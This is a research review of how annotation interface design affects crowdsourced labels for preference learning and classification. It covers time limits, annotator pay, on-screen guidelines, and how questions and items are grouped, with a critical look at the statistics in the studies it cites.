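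With no time limit, the median judgment took about 13 seconds. Judgments that took roughly 5 to 50 seconds agreed most with the experts. Another group then judged the same documents, but each document disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds. People could answer before or after it disappeared. The table shows agreement with expert labels as Cohen's kappa, with the United States first and India second. The first row uses experts' four-level ratings. The others use TREC's yes-or-no labels, with different rules for matching them to the participants' four-level answers.

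| Reference | No limit | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-level ratings | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| TREC, yes = top level, no = bottom level | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.35 |
| TREC, yes = top two levels | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| TREC, yes = top three levels | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.50 |

Maddalena concludes that time limits improve quality, but these figures support that only weakly. Compared with no limit, the 15-second limit raised agreement in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three, while the 30-second limit lowered it in six. A loose limit is unlikely to do harm if a tight one helps, so much of the variation is probably noise. Part of the reported improvement comes from a mismatch in the no-limit figures for the TREC labels. The thesis gives these as 0.28 and 0.24, which are close to its results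 for individual annotators, but the pooled labels had reached 0.34 and 0.36.

The data do support the more modest claim that a 15-second limit did little or no harm. Even shorter limits had mixed results. In a separate experiment with other documents, agreement with the four-level ratings among American participants was 0.52 at 15 seconds, 0.51 at seven and 0.39 at three. Among participants in India, it had already dropped from 0.43 to 0.36 at seven seconds. The published version, *Crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella, De Nart et al., 2016), reports the best quality at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

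Lim and colleagues tested much shorter time limits on pictures. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, another platform for paid online tasks, and trained them to recognise ten breeds of dog. Each picture then vanished after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, depending on the group. After the researchers merged two breeds that people kept confusing, accuracy was 88.3%, 97.8% and 96.0% respectively. With ten people per group, the slight drop at the longest limit may be due to chance. Boredom could also explain it, since the answer buttons stayed locked until the picture had gone, and four of the ten people in that group complained that the task was too slow.

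The experiment had no group without a time limit, so Lim and colleagues compared their results with CIFAR-10H, an older dataset in which people sorted small, blurry images into broad categories such as frogs and trucks. They found no significant difference between it and their one-second group. The images, categories and recruitment platform all differed, so the comparison does not show that a limit is harmless. They also conclude from a mood questionnaire that people prefer shorter limits, but the test statistic they report (737) is impossible for a sample of 30, so the analysis must have counted each person many times.

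Giving annotators less time does not necessarily make their labels worse if they can find the relevant evidence quickly. For example, a reader can often tell from a few lines that a document is off topic. Annotators may also spend extra time on distractions, or on items they will get wrong anyway. In CIFAR-10H, about 95% of participants spent longer on average on the images they got wrong than on those they got right.

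When each label takes less time, the same budget also pays for more labels, and a majority vote can make up for some of the lost accuracy. Suppose one annotator is right 80% of the time after a minute. If three annotators spend 20 seconds each, are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, slightly less often than the single annotator.

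Errors made under time pressure are unlikely to be independent, though, since annotators who don't have time to read both responses may all choose the longer one or the one that opens more confidently. Time limits also reduce accuracy much more on some items than on others. In the dog study, accuracy on pictures where the animal was small fell from 95% at one second to 69% at a tenth of a second.

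For preference labels, a limit of 15 or 30 seconds would usually be far too short to read two 200-word responses, which may differ only in a factual error near the end of one. A limit of several times the expected reading time is easier to defend because it would rarely interrupt anyone who is reading and would still release comparisons that an annotator has abandoned.

### Who pays for the wait

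Under piece-rate pay, a cooldown lowers annotators' hourly earnings. Someone who earns 25 cents per label and needs a minute for each makes $15 an hour. A 15-second cooldown after each label cuts this to $12. An annotator who needs only 30 seconds per label loses more, going from $30 to $20, because the wait is a larger share of each cycle. *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (2020) found that experienced workers use shortcuts to finish faster and so raise their hourly wage. A cooldown removes part of that gain whether or not the fast work was careless.

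Under hourly pay, the developer bears the cost. At $15 an hour, the same cooldown raises the price of each of the slower annotator's labels from 25 to about 31 cents. A developer who pays per label can take on this cost by raising the rate to match, and has a practical reason to, because an unpaid cooldown might cause some of the carelessness it was meant to prevent. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research which found that workers who feel a task takes too long for its reward often leave or put in less effort.

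Fair pay was also the main reason Lim and colleagues proposed upper limits. Requesters often set a flat fee based on the average time in a pilot study. In one case the paper cites, they paid 168% more than they would have if they had known the actual average, and in another, they paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage. A limit makes the time per item more predictable, but Lim and colleagues warn that a timer lasting several minutes would tie workers to one task and make it harder to take breaks. They recommend letting people answer before the time runs out, citing earlier research that delays harm performance. Crowd-work platforms advertise the freedom to choose when and for how long to work (Lascău, 2024), and cooldowns also take away some of that freedom by making workers wait after every label.

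## Guidelines that stay on the screen

Delays and breaks may give annotators more time to judge, but annotators also need to know what to judge by. Developers usually tell them in written guidelines. A rule for comparisons might be "If both responses are correct, prefer the shorter one." A developer can change how this rule affects the labels in four ways:

- Rewriting it, for instance by adding "unless the longer one explains its reasoning", changes what the guidelines say.
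- Practice comparisons with feedback train annotators in the rule before they start.
- A link or button makes the rule available on request.
- Printing the rule beside every comparison makes it a persistent guideline.

Studies often change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from visibility.

### What a permanent panel is for

An annotator who reads the guidelines once may forget a rule by the hundredth comparison, or remember it but apply it differently. Someone who starts out rejecting every response with a factual error may let small errors pass after seeing hundreds of sloppy responses, and the reward model then learns from two standards as if they were one. Looking up a rule also lowers the hourly pay of annotators who are paid per label, which tempts them to guess. If a comparison takes a minute and finding the right passage takes another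 20 seconds, their hourly rate for that comparison falls by a quarter.

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) describes annotators who kept switching between a spreadsheet and a separate document or printout to look things up, especially at the beginning of a task. They also scrolled back through their own earlier labels to stay consistent. This suggests that some of them worry about their labels drifting, though copying an earlier label also repeats any mistake in it.

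Annotators may stop noticing a permanent panel, because text that never changes gives them little reason to look at it again. The panel also takes space from the responses and slows down anyone who keeps reading it. Rereading a 150-word panel before every pair of 200-word responses would add more than a third to the reading.

Long guidelines don't fit beside a comparison. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 300-page document that Facebook's moderators used. A panel could show only a summary of it, and annotators who trust the summary may never check the full document for exceptions. A panel also doesn't settle what a vague word such as "helpful" means. An annotator can read the panel before every label and still interpret the word more loosely each week.

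### Showing annotators the figures behind a rule

The closest controlled work on learning from preferences is by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. People in their driving game compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried to get them to follow one of two rules. The first is to prefer the path with the higher score so far, which is the sum of the points earned on it. The second is to prefer the path with less regret, the number of points lost compared with perfect play:

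regret = best score possible from the start − (score so far + best score still possible from the end)

Suppose path A picks up a coin while driving three squares away from the goal, and path B drives three squares towards the goal on plain road. A has the higher score so far, at −2 to B's −3. But A ends six squares further from the goal, so it will lose six more points than B on the way there. Subtracting A's one-point lead leaves its regret five points higher than B's.

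The training algorithm has to assume that annotators followed one of these rules, and it puts that rule's quantity into the same logistic formula that links rewards to ordinary preference labels. If annotators followed the other rule, the algorithm will learn the wrong rewards.

In the first experiment, MTurk workers each answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. All of them had seen both quantities while learning the game. During labelling, one group saw the score so far for each path, a second group saw the regret and the two figures used to calculate it, and a control group saw only the paths. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

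The second experiment used training instead. People recruited through Prolific learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised on 18 pairs with feedback on 12 of them, and then labelled 50 pairs without any figures on screen. The question above each pair also named the rule, for example "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment tested training and wording together. In a follow-up, people received the same training but then labelled paths in a space game with different graphics and points.

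The last experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to suggest the score so far, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to suggest regret.

The table shows the share of labels that matched each rule.

| What the researchers changed | Rule | Participants, changed / control | Control | Changed |
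|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown during labelling | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
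| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

These percentages measure how closely people's labels followed a rule, not how accurate the labels were. Showing the figures had a large effect on conformity to both rules. In the original game, training also increased conformity to both, while the reworded question helped only with the rule based on the score so far. In a version of the game with random teleports, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved labels towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards a different rule.

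Training in regret did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained in the score so far, and they were less confident that they could work out the quantity they had been taught. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. The researchers also point out that the control group already followed the regret rule in 72.9% of its labels, which left less room for improvement. The same training had raised conformity in the original game only to 75.4%, so even if it had carried over fully, the effect might have been hard to detect with ten people.

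The effect sizes are less certain than they look in the table. The significance tests for these percentages treat every label as independent, but ten people produced about 500 labels, and labels from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also removed people who failed a comprehension check or made an obviously bad choice. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

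In the display experiment, no two people saw the same pairs, and the groups saw different mixtures of pairs. A second round of data collection, using pairs in which one path ended early, produced 1,173 and 1,030 pairs for the two groups with figures but only 375 for the control group. Some of the difference in conformity may therefore come from the pairs rather than the display.

Closer adherence to a rule also did not guarantee a better reward model. People trained to judge by the score so far followed that rule much more often, yet the rewards learned from their labels produced good driving less often than those learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the rule. If every path has three moves, adding the same number of points to every move raises both paths' scores equally and changes no label, but it can change whether finishing quickly is worthwhile.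 In contrast, displaying the figures generally led to better driving under both rules.

### Why this is not a test of a guideline panel

The display experiment comes close to isolating the effect of visibility, because all the groups had seen the quantities in training and only some saw them while labelling. However, the figures also gave annotators new information about each pair. With a guideline panel that read "prefer the path with the higher score", annotators would still have to add up the scores themselves. The display showed the totals, so they only had to compare two numbers.

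Calculating those numbers also required the point value of everything in the game, which is what the developer is trying to learn in ordinary preference labelling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the display as a proof of concept and present the training and the reworded questions as the practical methods. They also note that the rules differ only when a comparison covers a series of decisions. Most comparisons of chatbot responses involve a single step, where the rules largely coincide.

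A developer who doesn't know the reward can still compute some facts about a chatbot's response, such as its word count or whether its code runs. The experiment suggests that annotators might rely heavily on these facts when they are displayed, even if nobody asks them to. Displaying whether the code runs would then help, but displaying the word count could easily encourage annotators to judge by length.

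The reworded questions are more like a persistent guideline, since annotators see a few words of instruction every time they read the question. They take up almost no space and add almost no reading time. By contrast, people who were taught a rule took about twice as long to finish as people who were not, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75.

### Documentation inside the labelling tool

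Henley and Piorkowski responded to the window-switching they had seen by building CAL, a tool that shows a definition and examples next to each category unless the annotator hides them. They compared it with an Excel spreadsheet in a study of ten people at a large technology company, only two of whom had labelled data before. Each person used each tool for 25 minutes, in an order that varied between people, to judge whether messages in customer-service conversations with a chatbot met three criteria for good conversation. They could also open the rules as PDF files, so the guidelines were available on request even when they used the spreadsheet.

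Every participant reported that CAL took no more mental effort than the spreadsheet. The number of labels they completed differed by less than 2% between the two tools. Seven of the ten said they would rather use CAL in future, and the other three said it depended. The study has no results on label accuracy.

It is also unclear how much the visible definitions contributed, because CAL had other features. It blocked invalid label combinations, filled in some labels automatically, let people view earlier labels, and laid the messages out as a conversation. Five people complained that the spreadsheet was hard to read, which alone could explain the difference in effort. The most praised feature was a question-mark button that led annotators through a series of yes-or-no questions and then chose the label for them. The button gave help only on request, and it replaced the annotator's overall judgment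 with answers to smaller questions.

A second study shows why ratings of effort cannot replace measures of accuracy. Ara, Salemi and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, asked 13 emergency-response volunteers whether tweets about a hurricane concerned transport or damaged infrastructure. Each volunteer labelled 40 tweets with each of three on-screen aids. The first coloured the keywords. The second showed a language model's reasons for and against the label. The third marked words that had confused earlier annotators and explained background missing from the tweet.

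| Aid | Mean time for 40 tweets | Accuracy | "Enables fast annotation", rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured keywords | 16.59 min | 57% | 3.54 |
| Reasons for and against | 25.23 min | 54% | 3.15 |
| Confusing words and background | 23.05 min | 57% | 4.69 |

The third aid, which included reasons, took about 13 seconds longer per tweet than coloured keywords, with no significant difference in accuracy. The volunteers still rated it best for both speed and accuracy. If people can misjudge an interface this badly, the favourable ratings for CAL are weak evidence that its labels are good.

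The answers were evenly split between yes and no, so guessing would achieve 50% accuracy, and all three accuracy figures are close to that. Ara and colleagues had chosen tweets that earlier beginners got wrong. They included no condition without an aid, so the results don't show whether any of the aids helped. The third aid drew on explanations that experts and beginners had given for the same tweets, which makes its poor result more discouraging.

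These aids were different for every tweet, so people had to read new text each time. A fixed panel would probably slow them down less once they knew it, but they might also stop looking at it. People don't always read the text next to an item before they decide. One volunteer described answering a question, then reading the help text and changing the answer.

### Good rules behind a link

An experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides the best evidence that the content of guidelines can matter more than their visibility. They divided 60 MTurk workers in the UK into three groups of 20, and every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. An earlier panel of three annotators had split two to one on every post.

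The first group gave their personal opinion. The second judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", with detailed criteria behind a link. The third answered the same question but saw only a one-sentence definition in the prompt. It defined hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or someone because they belong to one.

| Group | Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
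|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | Behind a link | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | In the prompt | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. The figures of 0.20 and 0.15 are so low because most labels fell into one category, which means annotators would often have agreed by chance.

The short definition did not improve agreement, although it was always visible. Agreement rose by about 20 percentage points with the detailed criteria, which people had to click a link to read. Opening the link was optional, but people must have done so often enough to learn the criteria. Some of the high agreement could still be shared mistakes from misreading the same passage. Because the groups differed in both the content and the placement of the rules, the experiment cannot show whether the detailed criteria would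 have worked even better in a permanent panel.

Other studies have the same limitation. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) had MTurk workers find images that the instructions did not clearly cover, then added these to the instructions as examples. Image labels became more accurate, but the study changed the content of the guidelines, not their visibility. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) also varied content, comparing short text, longer text, and longer text with pictures. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) kept the instructions the same across two MTurk interfaces, but two people designed them independently, so the interfaces could differ in many other ways. In the hate-speech experiment that varied the number of questions per screen, all the groups could reopen the definitions.

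A direct test would give all annotators the same guidelines and training, then randomly assign them either a panel that always shows the guidelines or a button that opens them. The results would also show why a panel helps. If it prevents forgetting or drift, the gap in accuracy between the groups should grow over the session. If it mainly saves people the effort of looking things up, the gap should appear early and be largest for comparisons that depend on a rarely used rule. If annotators stop noticing the panel, any early advantage should shrink.

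### Whose preference does the label record?

Some people would object to persistent guidelines even if they worked perfectly, because RLHF labels are supposed to reflect what people prefer. If annotators follow an on-screen rule to prefer the shorter response, their labels will favor short responses whether or not anybody likes them. This problem is probably worse when annotators see the rule before every choice than when they read it a week earlier.

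Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found signs of this kind of obedience. They asked people trained to compare paths by the score so far how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better. The average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), yet about three quarters of their labels matched the rule. People trained to use regret averaged 6.3, so the regret rule was much closer to what they already believed.

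Many projects want annotators to follow the guidelines even when they disagree with them. A social media company training a moderation system, for example, needs labels that follow its policy. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, the developer wants to learn what different annotators believe. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they warn against leaving the choice open, because the resulting labels neither apply one standard consistently nor give a clear picture of people's views.

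The choice also determines how to interpret agreement. In a prescriptive project, disagreement suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that they are unclear, so a panel that raises agreement has probably improved the labels. In a descriptive project, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, which the same panel may hide. A moderation team would therefore welcome the jump from 73.90% to 93.72%, but a researcher studying how people's views of hate speech differ would lose information.

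Preference labelling for chatbots is partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. Developers ask which response people prefer, but they often also have a policy on accuracy or safety, and they usually train one reward model on everyone's labels. Röttger and colleagues point out that reducing descriptive labels to a single answer conceals disagreement and can discard minority views. A developer who does this anyway has less reason to avoid written rules, which at least let outsiders see and challenge the standard the developer chose.

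Annotators are not neutral when they have no guidelines. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators interpreted principles such as "helpful" and "harmless" differently, and other work in which people changed their answers because they knew they were training an AI. Even with guidelines, annotators must use some personal judgment because no set of rules covers every case.

The objection applies most strongly to rules that tell annotators what to value, such as brevity, and less to rules that only tell them how to express their values. For example, the rule "Judge only what happened on this path" leaves people free to decide whether coins matter more than road surface. In principle, such a rule can make their values easier to recover, because the training algorithm can model how they arrived at their labels. A descriptive project can also keep a guideline on the screen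 to protect personal opinion. The first group in the hate-speech study, for example, saw a request to disregard what other people might think of the post.

Annotators could also report which rule they followed for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotation projects usually do not record this, and proposes storing it with the label. Having to name the rule would give annotators a reason to consult the panel. If they could also answer "none of these", a developer could separate labels that apply the policy from labels that express the annotator's own preference. However, this would add a decision to every comparison, and hurried annotators could avoid the effort by always choosing the first rule in the list.

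## One item or one question at a time

Some projects ask annotators several questions about each comparison, such as which response is more accurate, which is clearer and which is better overall. The designer can put these questions on one screen or give each its own. The designer can also list several comparisons on a screen or show them one at a time. Showing one question at a time and showing one comparison at a time both count as single-item display, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Whether the two responses within a comparison appear together is a separate matter of layout.

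### What separation should achieve, and what it costs

When comparisons appear in a list, an annotator can miss a row, answer only the easy ones, or choose "A" in every row. Neighbouring items can also affect how each one is judged, since a mediocre response may look good just below a terrible one. Showing one comparison per screen removes the list and hides the neighbouring items.

An annotator who sees three questions about a single comparison at once may answer the first carefully and copy that answer to the others. Putting each question on its own screen makes it harder to miss and might lead to a separate judgment, although the annotator still remembers the previous answer.

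Both kinds of separation add clicks, which cost annotators money under piece-rate pay. Showing one item at a time also makes it harder to scroll back through old labels, as some annotators in Henley and Piorkowski's study did to stay consistent. Rereading is usually the largest drawback. Two 200-word responses take about a minute and a half to read, so if three annotators each answer one question about them, the reading takes nearly five minutes in total.

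### Two questions about the same tweet

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues compared five ways of arranging two questions: whether a tweet contained hate speech, and whether it contained offensive language. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific in November and December 2022 and randomly assigned each to one arrangement. Everyone read the same tutorial, could reopen the definitions at any time, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets under each arrangement.

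The single-screen group saw three options (hate speech, offensive language, neither) and could tick both hate speech and offensive language. Two groups answered the questions on consecutive screens, with the tweet shown again on the second. The last two groups answered one question for every tweet in their batch, then went through the batch again to answer the other. The table shows the share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or hateful, followed by the balanced accuracy of models trained on those labels.

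| Task structure | Offensive | Hateful | Model, offensive | Model, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
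| Whole batch for offensive language, then for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators gave the fewest labels of both kinds when the questions appeared on the same screen. The gap of about seven percentage points for offensive language is far too large to be chance, with roughly 180 people in each group. It might be smaller for ordinary tweets, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many disputed cases. Earlier annotators had disagreed on 64% of the sample.

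The experiment shows that the labels changed but not whether they became more accurate, because there was no reference answer. If 52% of the tweets are really offensive, the single screen gave about the right total and the split screens inflated it. If the true figure is 59%, people using the single screen missed some offensive tweets. Kern and colleagues chose not to treat the tweets' original labels as the truth, and they do not recommend any of the five structures over the others.

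They offer two explanations for the low totals on the single screen, but their data cannot distinguish between them. People may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on, even when both applied. Because hate speech was listed first, this would mostly reduce the offensive language labels, which is what happened. Alternatively, seeing the two categories together may have made people focus on the difference between them and choose the better fit. The tutorial could have encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", although it also gave an example of a tweet that contained both.

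Both explanations concern boxes that people can leave empty. People ticked whatever applied on the single screen but answered a direct question about each category on the split screens, so the experiment changed the form of the answer as well as the number of screens. A comparison screen that requires an answer of "A" or "B" to every question would remove this source of missing labels, because nobody could leave a question blank.

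The order of the two screens mattered little. Annotators labeled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple test on about 9,000 labels per group gives a t of only about 2, so the difference is less certain than they report. Order mattered more when people went through the whole batch twice. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they judged offensiveness on the first pass and 54.4% when they judged it on the second. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

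### From the labels to the model

To test whether these differences affected a trained model, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each structure, ten times each, and averaged the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive labels that the model predicts correctly and the share of negative labels that it predicts correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

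For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored two to three points below the others. The test set combined labels from all five structures, so four fifths of it came from annotators who had seen the questions separately, which put the single-screen model at a disadvantage. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kern and colleagues report that the single-screen model also did worst across the test sets for the individual structures, and that models did no better on labels from their own structure than on others.

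For hate speech, the single-screen model ranked fourth of five on balanced accuracy but first on the probability of scoring a randomly chosen hateful tweet above a non-hateful one (80.6%, compared with 79.4–80.3% for the others).

These scores measure only how well a model predicts the labels. If every annotator flagged any tweet with a swear word, a model could predict their labels almost perfectly and still be bad at identifying offensive tweets. Agreement between the models is better evidence that the interface matters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four models trained on separated questions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 about which tweets were offensive. The single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. A reward model could learn the effects of a screen design in the same way, and nobody would notice if all the test labels came from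 the same screen. Partly for this reason, Kern and colleagues recommend using more than one task structure within a project.

### When one answer ends the task

An earlier experiment by mostly the same team found larger effects of order, possibly because of its design. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) studied 1,007 Prolific annotators who each labelled 20 tweets. Slides from a talk about the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describe its three task structures, each used with and without a "don't know" option.

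In one version, annotators chose the category that best fit the tweet: hate speech, offensive language or neither. In another, they first said whether the tweet contained hate speech, and only those who answered "no" then said whether it contained offensive language. The last version began with the question about offensive language, and only those who answered "yes" then said whether the tweet also contained hate speech.

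Kern and colleagues found that annotators put 41.3% of tweets under hate speech and 40.0% under offensive language when all the categories were on one screen. When the hate speech question came first, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%. When the offensive language question came first, they were 39.3% and 33.8%.

These results are consistent with motivated misreporting, survey researchers' term for giving whichever answer shortens the questionnaire. When the hate speech question came first, answering "yes" ended the questions about that tweet, and annotators said "yes" more often than in any other version. When the offensive language question came first, "no" ended the questions, and the share of tweets with either label fell to 73.1%, compared with 81–82% in the other versions. The wording may also have contributed to this drop, since annotators who found a politely phrased tweet hateful but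 not offensive could not label it hateful.

In the 2023 experiment, everyone answered both questions regardless of their first answer, and the effect of order on hate speech labels shrank from about seven points to 1.4. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the follow-up rule distorted the labels more than the order did. Beck (2025) similarly reports in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that annotators were less likely to correct a suggested label when flagging an error meant supplying the right value.

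Comparison screens can easily create the same incentive. If annotators must write a justification when they choose "much better" but not when they choose "slightly better", some will probably report weaker preferences than they have. Designers could instead ask for a justification after a random sample of answers, so that no choice means less work.

### Fifty-two questions about one video

*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), a study of video labelling, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about asking questions together. The researchers wanted to know which of 157 household activities, such as closing a book, appeared in each home video. They grouped the activities into 52 main questions, with follow-ups when the answer was yes, and asked MTurk workers from one to all 52 main questions per viewing. The clips lasted about 30 seconds and played at double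 speed.

This study had reference answers. Recall is the share of a video's known activities that the workers ticked, and precision is the share of their ticks that were right. The known activities came from the dataset's existing labels, which were incomplete. Other workers checked the ticks by marking when each activity happened.

In a test on 140 videos, putting all 52 questions together lowered recall from 56.3% to 45.0% but raised precision from 81.0% to 86.4%. It also cut the time for one complete pass over the questions from 8.61 minutes per video to 1.10. The time saved could pay for more passes by other workers. Sigurdsson and colleagues counted an activity as present if at least one worker ticked it. If each pass finds a share r of the activities, and passes miss things independently, then

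recall after n passes = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In a later comparison, they improved the one-question screen in two ways. They kept the questions the same across all the videos in a task, and they mixed in questions whose answer was known to be yes, because workers became uneasy when every answer was no. One pass with this screen took 7.1 minutes and achieved 66.7% recall and 83.0% precision. Three passes with 52 questions took 3.8 minutes and achieved 76.7% recall and 83.8% precision. Five passes took 6.3 minutes and raised recall to 85.3%, with precision at 81.2%.

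Extra passes helped less than they would have if each pass missed activities independently. If one pass finds 45% of the activities, three independent passes would find 83% and five would find 95%. The comparison is rough because the 45% comes from the earlier test, but some activities were probably hard for everyone to spot.

The low recall with one question per viewing is surprising, since those workers had only one thing to look for. The timings suggest that many of them did not watch the whole clip. They averaged about ten seconds per viewing (52 viewings in 8.61 minutes), but an average clip takes 15 seconds even at double speed. The researchers also noticed that workers with a single question seemed to hurry through the video, while those with more questions paused and rewound more. Splitting up the questions may have kept workers from skipping any of them, but it may also have encouraged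 workers to skip parts of the video.

The same study tested whether workers should have to answer every question. On 100 videos, some workers ticked only the activities they saw, while others had to answer yes or no to each question. Both groups saw many questions on the screen at once. Requiring every answer lowered recall from 63.3% to 55.7% and precision from 88.8% to 84.6%, and raised the time per video from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes. Sigurdsson and colleagues conclude that workers do better when they concentrate on the video and skim the questions. Some workers may also have clicked "no" repeatedly to get through the long list, since most answers were no. Asking for a 20-word description of the video added 36 seconds but did not clearly improve accuracy.

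### What could reconcile the two studies

In both the tweet and video studies, people gave fewer positive answers when the questions shared a screen. The tweet annotators gave about 78 labels per 100 tweets on the single screen and 87 to 91 with the other structures. The video workers gave 3.62 positive answers per video with 52 questions together and 5.36 with one at a time. The video study could check the extra answers. Some were activities that other workers had missed, and others were activities that weren't there. The extra labels in the tweet study may well have been a similar mix of correct and incorrect labels.

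The two studies also separated the questions in different ways. Kern and colleagues asked the same person both questions, so the second reading of a tweet took a few seconds at most. In the video study, when a worker was given only one question, somebody had to play the clip again for each remaining question. This replaying mattered more for longer clips. For clips under 20 seconds, the number of questions per viewing made little difference to recall for a given amount of time. For clips of 40 to 60 seconds, 4.4 minutes of work achieved 62.7% recall with 52 questions per viewing and only 37.4% with five.

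Two long chatbot responses are more like a long video clip than a tweet, which favours asking one annotator all the questions about them. But the case for cheap repeated passes is weaker for comparisons, because votes for A and B cancel out. When workers tick the activities they see in a clip, their ticks add up, so one worker can catch an activity that another missed.

The tweet and video tasks also differed in the number of questions and the balance of answers. Answering two questions about a tweet that is quite likely to be offensive takes little effort, but it is tedious to answer 26 or more questions about a video when nearly all the answers are "no". A comparison with three criteria is closer to the tweet task in these respects, so the harm from forced answers in the video study may not carry over to it.

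A designer could also keep both responses on the screen and show the questions beside them one at a time. This would separate the judgments without making the annotator reread everything, although neither study tested this design.

### How many criteria per comparison

Another way to shorten the list is to ask fewer questions. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal to collect preference labels for AI-generated images of public spaces. Annotators saw two images side by side and used a slider to say which was better on each criterion. There were six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. In pilot trials, people found it difficult to judge all six at once and felt they were making less progress. The six sliders also took up so much space that the images had to shrink, which made details harder to see. The researchers therefore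 showed three randomly chosen criteria with each comparison.

Mushkani and colleagues report that this made people's engagement more meaningful, but they ran no controlled test of three criteria against six. The project is still relevant because it involved real preference labels and because it identifies a problem not covered in the tweet and video studies, which is that the questions take up screen space needed for the material. On a text comparison, extra questions would push part of a long response off the screen.

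Random selection has the drawback of limiting direct evidence about trade-offs between criteria. Each criterion appears in half the comparisons, and any particular pair appears together in only a fifth. A developer who wants to know whether people trade safety against comfort would have direct evidence from 200 of every 1,000 comparisons.

The sliders made skipped questions hard to detect. Their midpoint meant "no preference", so if a slider started there, an annotator who ignored a criterion left the same record as one who saw no difference. The project gathered 2,100 further judgments on whether training had improved the image model, and 1,100 of them were neutral. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) interprets the neutral answers as a sign of contested values. This may be right, but a separate "no difference" button would help rule out skipped questions.

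### Neighbouring items

Annotators who see one item per screen still remember earlier items. Eckman and colleagues report that, in the 2022 experiment, annotators labelled 51% of a middle group of tweets as hate speech when they had seen less hateful tweets first, and 33% when they had seen more hateful ones first. Beck describes this as initial evidence of a contrast effect, in which people judge an item as more different from the previous ones than they otherwise would.

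Contrast effects should distort comparisons less than they distort ratings of single responses. After a run of sloppy responses, an average response may look impressive, but so will the one next to it, and the annotator only has to say which is better. Ratings of how much better one response is could still shift, because they depend on what the annotator has come to regard as a large difference.

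Labels also drift over a session. Beck reports a 2024 study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on, whatever the tweets contained. He recommends showing items in random order so that these effects don't fall on the same items every time, though both effects remain. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, which uses the model to select the items whose labels would improve it most.

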